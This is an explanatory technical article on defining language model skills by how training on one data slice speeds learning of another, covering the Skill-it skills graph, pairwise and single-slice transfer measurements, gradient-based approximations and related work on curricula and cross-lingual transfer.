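# Defining language model skills by training dynamics and data order

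## What it means to define a skill by training

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. People often say these models have skills such as translation, arithmetic or writing code, but the word "skill" has no agreed technical meaning. One proposal defines a skill as something a model gets better at when it trains on a particular portion of text. Under this definition, two skills are related when training on one changes how fast the model learns the other. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a formal definition and a method for choosing training data in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*.

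### Training, loss and mixtures

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 9/10 gives about 0.11. Training consists of many gradient steps, which adjust the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, often billions of them. In each step, the training program computes the average loss on a batch of text, works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower that loss, and moves each parameter slightly in that direction.

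Loss on the training text can fall because the model has memorised it, so researchers also compute the loss on text they kept out of training, called the validation loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.39 means a perplexity of about 4, which is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. Most of the evidence about skills defined by training uses validation loss. This is a slightly indirect measure of skill, since a model can get better at predicting the wording of a text without answering any more questions correctly.

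Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training is next-token training from scratch on a very large and varied body of text. Continual pre-training continues this training on an existing model, usually with a different selection of text. Fine-tuning is further training aimed at a narrower target, such as one task or a style of answering. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented this process for a family of open models. They pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens picked to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, ran a shorter stage on long documents, and then fine-tuned. Chen, Roberts and colleagues use two of these terms differently. In their experiments, "continual pre-training" means trying to learn every skill in the training set, and "fine-tuning" means trying to learn one or a few of those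 skills.

A data slice is any subset of the training data that a rule picks out, such as all the Spanish text, all the text from one website, or one cluster in an automatic grouping. Researchers usually call a slice defined by its source a domain. A mixture is the list of proportions in which training samples from the slices. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write it as a vector of non-negative weights (k₁, …, kₙ) that sum to one, where kᵢ is the probability of sampling from slice i. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives the mixture for the first stage of Olmo 3 as 76.9% web text, 12.6% academic PDFs, 7.1% code and 3.4% mathematics. The older C4 dataset is entirely web text.

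Two simple rules serve as defaults. Stratified sampling gives every slice the same weight, while proportional sampling weights each slice by how much text it contains. Finding a better mixture takes a lot of compute, because the only direct way to evaluate a mixture is to train a model on it. Researchers therefore usually test mixtures on proxy models, which are much smaller than the target model. A mixture also doesn't specify the order of the data. Two training runs can use the same proportions of code and web text, but one might shuffle them together while the other puts all the code last.

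### Three ways to divide three-digit addition

Suppose a model can add 606 and 879. How many skills is that? The answer depends on which of three questions a researcher asks.

The first question is which scores rise and fall together across models. A researcher would test many models on addition and a range of other tasks. If the models that add well also subtract and solve word problems well, then addition is just one sign of a broader mathematical ability, a latent capability factor. This method doesn't show how models handle the separate digits, because a normal test marks the whole sum right or wrong. Ordinary model development already groups tests in a similar way. Ettinger and colleagues averaged scores over clusters of tasks that assess similar capabilities, partly because small models' scores on single tasks are noisy.

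To find which internal parts perform addition, a researcher would instead alter or switch off pieces of the network and see which sums go wrong. This might reveal one component that adds the two digits in a column and another that detects a carry, both active in every column. Addition would then split by operation, into column-adding and carrying.

Chen, Roberts and colleagues used this same addition task to study which data teach which skills. Each training example required a single digit of the answer, such as the ones digit of 106 + 071 (7) or the hundreds digit of 606 + 879 (4). They treated each digit position as a skill with its own slice of the data. A model trained on a balanced mixture of ones-digit and tens-digit examples reached a validation loss of 0.01 on the ones digit in 32% fewer steps than a model trained on ones-digit examples alone.

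This result is odd because, in arithmetic, the tens digit depends on the ones digit through the carry, not the other way around. The tens-digit examples may give the model indirect practice on the ones column, since the right answer depends on whether that column carries. Whatever the reason, the link comes from how a certain model learns from certain examples, and it could not have been inferred from the structure of the task.

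The three divisions can differ without any of them being wrong. For example, a model could use all the same internal components for two digit positions and still need separate training examples for each before it gets both right.

### Where the idea comes from

Educational psychologists debated prerequisites long before language models existed. In a recorded talk for instructional designers, Robert Gagné described the learning hierarchy as a way to break an intellectual skill into the simpler skills that compose it. The classic example is a 1961 study of linear equations by Gagné and Paradise. Phillips's summary in *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences* says that learners who had the relevant subordinate skills showed high transfer to the new skill, while those who lacked them showed very little.

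Gagné also needed a way to check that a proposed hierarchy was right. For each pair of neighbouring levels, he looked at who had passed which level. A learner who passes the higher level but fails the lower one contradicts the hierarchy. Learners who pass both or fail both are consistent with it. His ratio was

(passed both + failed both) / (passed both + failed both + passed only the higher)

and a value of 0.90 or more counted as confirmation.

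This ratio is very easy to satisfy. Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, built a 33-level hierarchy for whole-number addition and tested children in grades 3 to 6. One version of the test followed the hypothesised order, and the other shuffled the items within the easier half and within the harder half. With 111 children taking each version, the mean ratio was 0.97 for the logical order and 0.96 for the partly random one. A child who has mastered all 33 levels counts as confirming any order, and a child who fails both levels of a pair counts as confirming either order of that pair. In the same year, White and Gagné (1974), in *Past and future research on learning hierarchies*, proposed that research into whether hierarchies were valid was virtually at an end, given the support from recent studies. Phillips and Kane showed that this statistic cannot establish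 a hierarchy from test scores, because scores taken after the learning is over give little evidence of which skills depended on which others during it. They did not show that hierarchies are false.

Teaching experiments test the question more directly, but their results were mixed. Phillips cites several in which learners did reliably worse with scrambled material, and several others, some with design problems, in which the sequence made little difference. In 1973, Richard White had proposed a much stricter test, in which different groups learn the same k subtasks in every possible order, one order per group, to see which group learns best. This would require 120 groups for five subtasks and more than 10³⁶ for the 33 levels of the addition hierarchy.

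A researcher can copy a language model and train each copy on different data from an identical starting point, which no school can do with a child. But the number of possible orders grows as rapidly as it does for a child's lessons, so work on language models mostly compares only one or two slices of data at a time.

In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) proposed training machine learning models on easy examples first and gradually adding harder ones. They traced the idea to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on teaching a simple grammar to a network, and acknowledged that Rohde and Plaut had seriously questioned his conclusions in 1999. In one experiment, they trained a network to sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Some runs began with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best when it spent half of the maximum training time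 on these special cases before moving to the full variety of shapes. A network trained on the two sets combined did significantly worse, so the extra examples could not explain the gain.

Their language experiment gave a weaker result. The network began with passages that used only the 5,000 most frequent words, and the vocabulary grew by 5,000 words with each pass through Wikipedia until it reached 20,000. The error measure was the average logarithm of the rank the network gave the correct word. The final error was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, a small but statistically significant difference.

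Someone has to decide what counts as easy in a curriculum in this sense, and Bengio and colleagues admitted that their definition leaves a lot up to the teacher. It also ranks all examples on a single scale from easy to hard. Defining skills by training replaces that ranking with a separate comparison for each pair of data slices, based on whether training on one helps the model learn the other. The result can differ by direction.

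*Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) had already taken this pairwise approach in computer vision, measuring transfer among 26 visual tasks such as detecting edges, estimating depth and classifying scenes. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls it the first large-scale empirical study of such relationships. The researchers used images of building interiors with labels for every task on every image, so that differences between image collections would not be mistaken for differences between tasks. They trained one network per task, then froze the part of each network that turns an image into an internal representation. Using far less data, they trained a small add-on to solve a second task from that representation. If the add-on did well, the representation learned for the first task contained information that was easy to use for the second.

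The links between tasks had a direction, sometimes a counterintuitive one. Zamir and colleagues found that transfer worked better from surface normals (the direction each surface faces) to depth than the reverse, even though normals follow from depth by simple calculus. Using the map of links cut the labelled data needed for a set of 10 tasks by about two-thirds with nearly the same performance, and transfer plans based on it did much better than randomly chosen ones. Building the map took roughly 3,000 trained transfers and 47,886 GPU hours. The researchers cautioned that the results are in principle specific to the models and data, and that people had chosen the list of tasks. Both cautions apply to language models, where it is even less obvious which tasks to list.

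### Why the choice of definition matters

Changing the training data is often the most direct way for a developer to change what a model can do.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a test of four data mixtures for adding an ability to the model Steerling-8B. Each run started from a checkpoint already trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and added 10 billion tokens from one mixture. Only a balanced mixture with added code improved every benchmark, and only the mixture of code alone brought no substantial improvement overall. Code evidently helped when combined with other data but not by itself, which is the kind of dependence between slices of data that a definition based on training is meant to capture. The four runs can identify the best of these mixtures, but they give little guidance on what a fifth should contain.

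Correlations between benchmark scores can help to guess one score from another, but they don't show how an ability will change if a developer halves the share of code in the training data. As background, *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes several families of methods that try to forecast good data mixtures from small experiments, since trial and error at full size costs too much.

The definition of a skill matters most obviously when a developer wants to remove that skill. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical ability as a stand-in for a capability a developer might not want. They argue that adversaries can easily bypass methods applied after training, so they filtered medical content out of the pre-training text instead. For their largest models, this amounted to a 7,000-fold slowdown in compute on the medical domain. Filtering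 individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents, with less harm to the abilities they wanted to keep. Such a filter depends on a judgement about which text teaches which skill. If ordinary biology text also teaches medicine, the model can regain part of its medical ability from text the filter let through, and if medical text also teaches biology, the filter weakens both. Measuring how much training on each kind of text helps with the other subject would quantify both risks.

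## The definition of a skill and of a skills graph

To measure how much training on biology text helps a language model learn medicine, a researcher first has to define "skill" and "help". Chen and colleagues defined both in terms of training data.

### The two definitions

Let X be the set of all possible texts, f a language model, and L a measure of f's performance on a text. Chen and colleagues use the validation loss for L. A skill s is a unit of behaviour with an associated slice of data Xₛ ⊆ X. Training f on a dataset Dₛ taken from that slice must improve L on average over the rest of the slice, Xₛ \ Dₛ. The slice can be narrow or broad. Examples of skills include writing questions in Spanish about a set of Wikipedia articles and predicting the text of tax court rulings.

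The second definition relates skills to each other. The model has learned skill sⱼ once its average loss on unseen text from slice j drops to some chosen value. Write nⱼ for the amount of data it needs to get there when all the data come from slice j, and nᵢⱼ for the amount it needs when sampling uniformly from slices i and j together. (This shorthand isn't in the original.) The skills graph has an edge from sᵢ to sⱼ if

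nᵢⱼ ≤ nⱼ

A collection of skills is an "ordered skill set" if its skills graph is neither complete (with an edge from every skill to every other) nor empty.

The rule is strict because nᵢⱼ counts examples from both slices. In a balanced mixture only half the examples belong to slice j, so an edge means the model reached the chosen loss with at most half as many examples from slice j as it needs when trained on that slice alone. As a rough model, suppose one example from slice i is worth w examples from slice j for learning sⱼ. Then n mixed examples are worth n(1 + w)/2 examples from slice j, and nᵢⱼ ≤ nⱼ holds only when w ≥ 1, meaning that examples from slice i help the model learn sⱼ at least as much as examples from slice j do.

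*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker criterion than Chen and colleagues' rule. It measures transfer between languages by training models on half one language and half another. The score is zero when the bilingual model needs exactly twice as many tokens as a model trained only on the target language, since the second language then contributed nothing. Any w above zero counts as help. If each second-language token were worth half a target-language token (w = 0.5), the score would be clearly positive, but Chen and colleagues' rule would give no edge because the mixture would need a third more text in total.

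*TaskWeb* (Kim, Asai and colleagues, 2023) was more lenient still. It fine-tuned a model on the full dataset for a source task and then on 1,000 examples of a target task, and compared it with one fine-tuned on only those 1,000 examples. The comparison did not count the extra source data against the first model. Papers with different criteria could therefore disagree about whether slice i helps with slice j, even with identical models and data.

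### Complete, empty and intermediate graphs

Chen and colleagues excluded complete and empty graphs because only graphs between these extremes help in choosing which skills to combine. In a complete graph, every slice helps with every other, so random sampling from the whole dataset works as well as any other method. A random partition produces a complete graph because its slices are interchangeable, so nᵢⱼ = nⱼ, and the rule counts a tie as an edge. In an empty graph, no slice helps with any other, so the best way to learn a skill is to train only on that skill's data.

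They found datasets of all three kinds. Alpaca is a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, generated by an OpenAI model. They divided it into 38 types of instruction, such as "list", "edit" and "calculate", and got a graph with 97.4% of the possible edges. That is also the share of off-diagonal cells in a 38-by-38 table, so the graph may be complete. As the theory predicts, sampling the types equally lowered the average loss by only 0.007 compared with random sampling. The Pile of Law, a collection of legal and administrative text, gave a nearly empty graph when divided into its 31 sources, with 3.9% of the edges. Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions, had 42.7% of the edges when divided by task category, such as summarisation or sentiment analysis. All three groupings would look sensible to a person, so looking sensible is a poor guide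 to whether a grouping will be useful.

These densities, however, come from a shortcut. Chen and colleagues trained on each slice alone for a short run (150 steps for Alpaca and the Pile of Law) and drew an edge wherever the loss on another slice fell at all. This is a much weaker condition than nᵢⱼ ≤ nⱼ. Training on one type of example could lower the loss on all 38 types by teaching the model Alpaca's style of answer, even if examples of one type are a poor substitute for examples of another. Under the full definition, the Alpaca graph could be much sparser.

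In the Pile of Law result, a missing edge means that the loss on the second source stayed level or rose. Chen and colleagues treat an empty graph as a sign that the skills are independent, but interference between sources would also produce one. The difference matters to a developer because mixing sources that interfere does damage beyond the dilution that comes from mixing unrelated ones.

### Slices that speed up others

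LEGO is a synthetic reasoning task in which each example lists clauses in scrambled order and then asks for the value of one letter. A five-clause example might read: c = not b, a = 1, e = d, b = not a, d = c. The reasoning chain is a, b, c, d, e, and each letter takes one more step than the last. Chen and colleagues define skill i as giving the value of the i-th letter in the chain, so a question about c belongs to skill 3. Every value is 0 or 1, so a model that guesses has a loss of about 0.69.

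They continued training GPT-Neo, a small open language model with 125 million parameters, on different mixtures of these skills. Training on an equal mixture of skills 1, 2 and 3 reduced the loss on skill 3 to 0.01 in 35.9% fewer steps than training on skill 3 alone. The table lists this result with their three other demonstrations. Its last column is calculated from the step counts and the shares in each mixture.

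| Target skill | Mixed in equal parts with | Result, compared with training on the target alone | Target examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO skill 3 | LEGO skills 1 and 2 | Loss of 0.01 in 35.9% fewer steps | 21% as many |
| Ones digit in addition | Tens digit | Loss of 0.01 in 32% fewer steps | 34% as many |
| Spanish question generation | English question generation, Spanish question answering, English question answering | 4.1% lower loss after the same number of steps | 25% as many |
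| Stance detection | Text matching | 11% lower loss after the same number of steps | 50% as many |

Stance detection means judging whether a text supports or opposes a claim. Text matching also concerns the relation between two texts, so the link is plausible. The Spanish result is probably the most useful in practice, because direct examples of a rare skill run out quickly. Spanish makes up 5% of Natural Instructions and question generation 4%, but Spanish question generation makes up only 0.2%. The model did better at this skill when three-quarters of the direct examples were replaced.

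The definition requires testing one pair at a time, but only two of these experiments do so. The LEGO and Spanish mixtures each changed several slices at once. Chen and colleagues infer an edge to Spanish question generation from each of the other three slices in its mixture, but one comparison can't separate their effects. English question generation might be responsible for all of the improvement, while English question answering might reduce it.

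### Where measured help departs from logic

Like the addition result, some LEGO results go against the logic of the task, and they do so more clearly because LEGO's logical steps are known exactly. Training on a mixture of skills 3 and 4 gave roughly the same loss on skill 4 as training on skill 4 alone, even though one needs c, the third letter in the chain, to work out d, the fourth. Mixing in skill 2 did help, although it is a step further away.

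A theoretical result suggests one possible reason. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model must follow k steps in a row. Each step applies one rearrangement given in the prompt and another that the model must learn during training. The paper shows that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can solve this task with about log₂ k layers. One layer joins single steps into pairs, the next joins pairs into fours, and so on. Such a network builds a four-step answer from two-step results and doesn't use three-step ones. If GPT-Neo learned LEGO in a similar way, skill 4 would build on skill 2 rather than skill 3. This is speculation, since the tasks differ and Chen and colleagues don't propose it.

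Chen and colleagues also tried a version of LEGO in which the reasoning forms a tree instead of a chain. In the example a = 1, b = not a, c = a, d = not b, both b and c depend on a but not on each other, and d depends directly on b. Skills 2 and 3 (finding b and finding c) still helped each other. For skill 4 (finding d), training on a mixture with skill 2 took 2,700 steps to reach a loss of 0.01, while training on skill 4 alone took 2,100. The mixture was slower, so by their own definition there is no edge from skill 2 to skill 4, although they describe the mixture as having a minor benefit.

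But only half of the data in those 2,700 steps was for skill 4. That is equivalent to 1,350 steps, or 36% less skill 4 data than in the 2,100 steps of training on skill 4 alone. So adding skill 2 hindered learning if compute is scarce, but helped if examples of skill 4 are scarce. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about which measure they use, since they count only data from the target slice in one description of how they drew the LEGO edges and all training steps in another.

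Perhaps direct practice on a necessary step fails to help because training on skill 4 already exercises the earlier steps, so separate examples of them add little. Or skill 3 may be nearly as hard to learn as skill 4, and so offer the model no easier starting point. The loss curves are consistent with both explanations.

In ordinary pre-training, models also sometimes learn a composite skill before its parts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form or putting a word in capitals, and chained them into 38 composite tasks, such as doing both. They then checked when models from four families first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task came no earlier than its parts. In 19 it came before one part, and in 3, all involving the task of giving a word's first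 letter, it came before both. Logical structure evidently predicts a good deal about the order in which skills appear, but it fails in more than a quarter of cases. This evidence is observational, so it doesn't show whether more practice on a part would have made the composite appear earlier.

Both results are reasons not to draw the graph from intuition. *CurLL* (2025), a framework for testing how models learn a series of skills, used a language model to predict which skills are prerequisites for others and to rate each link from 1 to 5. The resulting graph had some obvious errors, such as listing a second-stage English skill as a prerequisite for a first-stage science skill. But even someone who judged logical structure perfectly would have drawn an edge from LEGO skill 3 to skill 4 and left out the edge from the tens digit to the ones digit, contrary to both results.

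### How much the definition rules out

Very few slices of data fail the first definition. Training a model on half of a phone book won't help it guess the numbers in the other half, but the model will learn how long the numbers are and how the entries look, so its loss on the unseen half will fall. The phone book therefore counts as a skill. Any two skills put together also tend to make a skill, so Spanish poetry plus tax law would count as one. A random tenth of the web would also count. Although the definition begins with the words "a unit of behavior", it doesn't set a natural size for a skill.

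The graph is supposed to distinguish useful groupings from useless ones, but it too rules out surprisingly little. Five skills have 20 possible edges, which allows 1,048,576 different graphs, and all but two of them are neither complete nor empty. Someone who drew the edges by tossing coins would almost always get an ordered skill set. Or suppose a researcher splits Spanish text at random into ten slices and adds an eleventh slice of chess games that neither helps the Spanish slices nor benefits from them. The ten Spanish slices all help one another, and the chess slice has no edges. This graph has 90 of its 110 possible edges and satisfies the definition, although there's no order among the Spanish slices. Phillips and Kane had found much the same problem with Gagné's ratio.

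The definition of "ordered" doesn't require the skills graph to be acyclic, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way. In an acyclic graph, no path of edges leads back to where it started, so the skills can be arranged so that each comes after the skills that help with it. The tree version of LEGO has no such arrangement, because skills 2 and 3 help each other.

In other data, the direction of transfer does matter. Kim and colleagues measured transfer among 22 language tasks and compared both directions for 210 pairs. The effect had the same sign in both directions for only 97 of them. Across pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much A helps B and how much B helps A (r = −0.11). The exceptions were mostly closely related languages, such as French and Spanish, which helped each other about equally. A graph with arrows therefore makes more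 sense than a simple measure of similarity. But arrows often run both ways between two skills, so a researcher can't assume that they will put the skills in a sequence.

An edge also isn't a fact about two slices alone. It depends on at least four other choices:

- **The model.** Kim and colleagues found that the pattern of transfer was more alike among different sizes of one model, T5, than between T5 and either GPT-2 or RoBERTa, which have different designs.
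- **What the model already knows.** A model fluent in Spanish would gain little from more Spanish text, so an edge out of Spanish could disappear during training.
- **The budget.** On LEGO, Chen and colleagues gave each run 6,000 steps and drew no edge if the loss hadn't reached 0.01 by then, even if it was still falling.
- **The loss that counts as "learned".** A mixture may get a model off the ground faster but finish more slowly, which would give an edge at a loose threshold and none at a strict one.

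Liu and colleagues ran into the last of these. Tasks emerged in a very consistent order across models (a mean rank correlation of 0.81) when they defined emergence as reaching a fixed accuracy, the same for every model. The agreement dropped substantially when they instead defined it as reaching a given fraction of each model's own best score.

The definition is too permissive as an account of what a skill is, and it would be a mistake to read a list of slices as an inventory of a model's abilities. Chen and colleagues present the definition as flexible, which clearly helps when choosing data, because a researcher can use training runs to test any grouping, including one that has no name. But requiring the graph to be "neither complete nor empty" is too weak a condition to decide anything. A better test is whether the graph predicts the result of training on a mixture that wasn't used to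 build it.

### "Prerequisite" or "helps"

Chen and colleagues call the skill at the start of an edge a prerequisite. A child who passed a higher level without passing the lower one was evidence against Gagné's hierarchies, but a similar result in a model would not be evidence against an edge in a skills graph. If training on tens-digit examples helps the model learn the ones digit faster, the graph has an edge from the tens digit to the ones digit, even if the model never gets a tens digit right.

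The definition works badly for true prerequisites because it compares training on the mixture with training on the target alone, which makes sense only if the target can be learned alone. If it can't, nⱼ is infinite, so nᵢⱼ ≤ nⱼ holds for any nᵢⱼ and every slice gets an edge to sⱼ, including slices that don't help. In their experiments on LEGO and addition, Chen and colleagues avoided this by drawing an edge only when the mixture reached the required loss.

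Wang and colleagues describe something much closer to a real prerequisite. They proved that when every training example is a k-step problem, a broad class of learning methods needs data or computation that grows exponentially with k. Theorists commonly use this class to model the gradient steps that train networks. If the training data also include problems with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, the requirement grows only polynomially. For large k, including the shorter problems determines whether the model learns the task at all, whereas the speed-ups on LEGO and addition were about a third.

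Even in this case, the easier problems don't have to come first. Wang and colleagues proved their guarantee both for a curriculum that moves from easy problems to hard ones and for training on all the problems at once. Chen and colleagues' test for an edge also mixes the two slices from the first step, so an edge records that one slice helps the model learn the other, but provides no evidence about whether the model should see one before the other.

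## How the links between skills are measured

Researchers measure the links between skills by training copies of a model on different slices and comparing the losses. Chen and colleagues give two procedures. One trains on pairs of slices and stays close to their definition of an edge, while the other trains on one slice at a time and needs much less compute. Both fill in a transfer matrix A, a table whose entry Aᵢⱼ (row i, column j) shows how training on slice i affects the loss on slice j. A positive entry means the training helps.

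### Training on pairs of slices

The pairwise procedure needs k slices with held-out text from each, a starting model, and a fixed budget of H training steps.

1. Compute the starting model's loss on every slice.
2. For each slice j, train a copy of the model on j alone for H steps and record how far the loss on j falls.
3. For each pair of slices i and j, train a fresh copy on the two together for H steps and record how far each loss falls.
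4. Draw an edge from i to j if the loss on j fell further in the joint run than in the run on j alone. The strength Aᵢⱼ is typically proportional to the difference.

Each joint run tests both directions between two slices, so k slices need k single runs plus k(k − 1)/2 joint runs. For 23 slices, that is 23 + 253 = 276 runs.

The definition fixes a loss and compares how much data each run needs to reach it, while the procedure fixes the amount of data and compares the losses. The two agree unless the loss curves cross. The procedure also doesn't count ties, so two random halves of the same text get an edge only if the joint run reaches a lower loss by chance.

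### Training on one slice at a time

The procedure that uses less compute trains a copy of the model on slice i alone, for fewer than H steps, and computes the loss on every slice before and after. If the loss on j fell, there is an edge from i to j, and the size of the drop gives the edge's strength. One run fills in a whole row of the matrix, so 23 slices take 23 runs.

The single-slice procedure also works when there is no training data for the target slices. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had 59 task categories for training and 12 reserved for testing. The pairwise procedure would have required training on the test categories. The single-slice procedure produced all 708 entries from 59 runs.

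They used the single-slice procedure for all their natural text and the pairwise one only for the addition and LEGO experiments. For LEGO, they drew an edge if either procedure produced one. For 23 categories of Natural Instructions, each entry was the change in loss over the first 100 steps. This takes 2,300 training steps, compared with 27,600 for 276 runs of the same length. The training run that used the resulting graph lasted 5,000 steps.

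Even the less compute-intensive procedure can use more compute than the training it is meant to improve. Measuring the links for RedPajama, a large open collection of pre-training text, took training on 1 billion tokens from each of seven sources, while the run that used those links had 3 billion tokens in total. A later method, Aioli, avoids separate runs by fitting the matrix during the main training run.

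### How the two rules can disagree

Suppose the loss on slice j starts at 3.0, and three copies of the model train for the same number of steps.

| Training data | Loss on j afterwards | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| j alone | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| i and j together | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| i alone | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The pairwise rule draws no edge from i to j, because 0.9 is less than 1.0. The single-slice rule draws an edge with a strength of 0.4. Both measurements are correct, because training on slice i helps a model learn j more than no training does, but much less than training on text from j itself. A developer with plenty of text from j should use the pairwise rule, and one with none should use the single-slice rule.

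Many developers have a small amount of text from j and can add text from i, a case that neither rule covers. They also need the loss halfway through the run on j alone, when that model had trained on as much of j as the joint run used in total. If the loss was 2.4 at that point, adding slice i lowered it by 0.3, to 2.1. If it was already 2.1, adding slice i made no difference. Recording this loss takes almost no extra work, since the run passes through that point anyway.

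The rules can also disagree in the opposite direction. Training on i alone might raise the loss on j because the model drifts towards the style of i, even though i helps when it is mixed with examples of j, which prevent the drift.

The single-slice rule's threshold of zero is also a problem, because random variation will produce an edge about half the time even if slice i has no real effect on j. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by running every transfer with eight random seeds and reporting the share of runs that improved, as well as the average change. One of their 22 tasks served only as a source, which left 21 targets with 21 possible sources each. With seven training setups and eight seeds, this required 24,696 runs. They needed separate runs for each direction because they trained on the source first and the target second.

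### What a single gradient step can reveal

The single-slice rule has an approximation that takes even less compute and needs no training runs. The gradient gᵢ lists how steeply the loss on slice i rises with each of the model's parameters. One step of plain gradient descent on slice i moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηgᵢ, where the learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

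For a small move, the loss on slice j changes by roughly the following sum. Multiply how far each parameter moved by how steeply the loss on j rises with that parameter, then add up the results. This sum is the inner product of the move and gⱼ. The move is −ηgᵢ, so

Lⱼ(θ − ηgᵢ) ≈ Lⱼ(θ) − η⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

Training on slice i helps with slice j when the inner product of their gradients, ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩, is positive. To fill in the matrix for 23 slices, a researcher computes 23 gradients and takes the inner product of each pair.

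Because ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ equals ⟨gⱼ, gᵢ⟩, this approximation gives a symmetric matrix, in which a step on i lowers the loss on j by exactly as much as a step on j lowers the loss on i. But measured matrices are often far from symmetric, as the results for tasks and languages showed, so the asymmetry must come from something the approximation leaves out.

The link between two skills can be asymmetric partly because training takes many steps. Over a long run on slice i, the total fall in the loss on j is roughly the sum of η⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ at every point the model passes through. A run on j takes the model through different points, where the gradients are different, so the total fall in the loss on i need not be the same. Curvature can also make the link asymmetric, because the next term in the approximation depends on how sharply the loss on j curves in the direction of gᵢ, which need not equal the curvature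 of the loss on i in the direction of gⱼ.

The link between two slices also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. For example, a model with two parameters might have gradients gᵢ = (3, 1) on slice i and gⱼ = (1, −2) on slice j. The inner product is 3 − 2 = 1, so at a learning rate of 0.01, a plain gradient step on either slice lowers the loss on the other by about 0.01. But Chen and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. On the first step of a run, this leaves little more than the signs, so gᵢ acts like (1, 1) and gⱼ like (1, −1). A step on i now raises the loss on j by about 0.01 instead of lowering it, while a step on j lowers the loss on i by about 0.02.

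The pairwise rule has a direction even in one plain gradient step. A joint step follows the average of the two gradients, so it lowers the loss on j by about η(⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ + ⟨gⱼ, gⱼ⟩)/2. A step on j alone lowers it by η⟨gⱼ, gⱼ⟩. The joint step does better only if

⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ > ⟨gⱼ, gⱼ⟩

In the two-parameter example, ⟨gⱼ, gⱼ⟩ is 5 and ⟨gᵢ, gᵢ⟩ is 10. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ is 1, much smaller than both, so the pairwise rule gives no edge in either direction, while the single-slice rule gives an edge in each direction.

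The inequality can hold only if gᵢ is longer than gⱼ, because an inner product is never larger than the product of the two gradients' lengths. For a single step, the pairwise rule can therefore draw edges only from slices with larger gradients to slices with smaller ones. Gradients tend to shrink as a model learns a slice, so part of what looks like a dependence between two skills may be a difference in how much of each the model has already learned.

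### Measuring affinity during one run

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, built a measure from these one-step effects. They worked on images, where one network performs several tasks using a shared set of parameters. During an ordinary training run on all the tasks, they applied the gradient of task i to the shared parameters, computed the new loss on task j, and recorded

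1 − (loss on j after the step) / (loss on j before the step)

They averaged this "affinity" over the run and used it to decide which tasks to train together. The measure is not symmetric, because it divides by the loss on the receiving task. To first order, it equals η⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩/Lⱼ. If the loss is 3 on task i and 1 on task j, the same overlap counts three times as much for j as for i. This kind of asymmetry reflects the size of the losses and doesn't show which task depends on which.

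In one test, each of nine tasks was to label a different attribute of face photographs. The training partner with the highest affinity was the best choice for two tasks and the worst for one. For the other six, it was at least as good as a random partner on average. Finding good groups by affinity was 22 times faster than a method based on training the tasks in pairs. On indoor scenes from the Taskonomy dataset, though, groups based on the angle between gradients, a symmetric measure, did just as well as groups based on affinity.

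The affinities also changed during training. In the first steps, all the tasks seemed to help one another by similar amounts, but differences soon appeared. Fifty and colleagues suggest that the network was at first learning general features of faces that every task needs. The nearly complete Alpaca graph, measured over only 150 steps, may reflect a similar early phase.

### Matrices for human and programming languages

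The pairwise approach has produced much larger matrices for languages. Longpre and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of a target language, then counted how many tokens a bilingual model needed to reach the same loss. If the first number is d and the second is D, their score is

2 − D/d

A score of 0 means that the second language contributed nothing, and under Chen and colleagues' definition there would be an edge only at a score of 1 or above. By this measure, the typical pair of languages interfered, with an average score of −0.23 for pairs that share a script, such as the Latin alphabet, and −0.39 for pairs that don't.

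A complete set of runs for 38 languages would have taken 741 models. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.85). They are good enough to find the most helpful languages, but an estimate close to zero could easily have the wrong sign. In a version of the single-slice procedure, Longpre and colleagues also took a model trained on more than 400 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and tracked its loss on 48 languages.

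They tested whether links between languages help predict the results of new mixtures, which is a better test of a matrix than its density. Their formula for the loss counts a token from another language as some fraction of a token from the target language. They fitted it to models trained on one language, on two, or on one very broad mixture, then predicted the loss for other mixtures. When all the other languages shared a single weight, the predictions had an R² of 0.66. Giving separate weights to the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target raised the R² to 0.82. This is good evidence that specific pairs of languages matter. It is weaker evidence that the measured scores had the right values, because the fitting started from those scores and then adjusted them.

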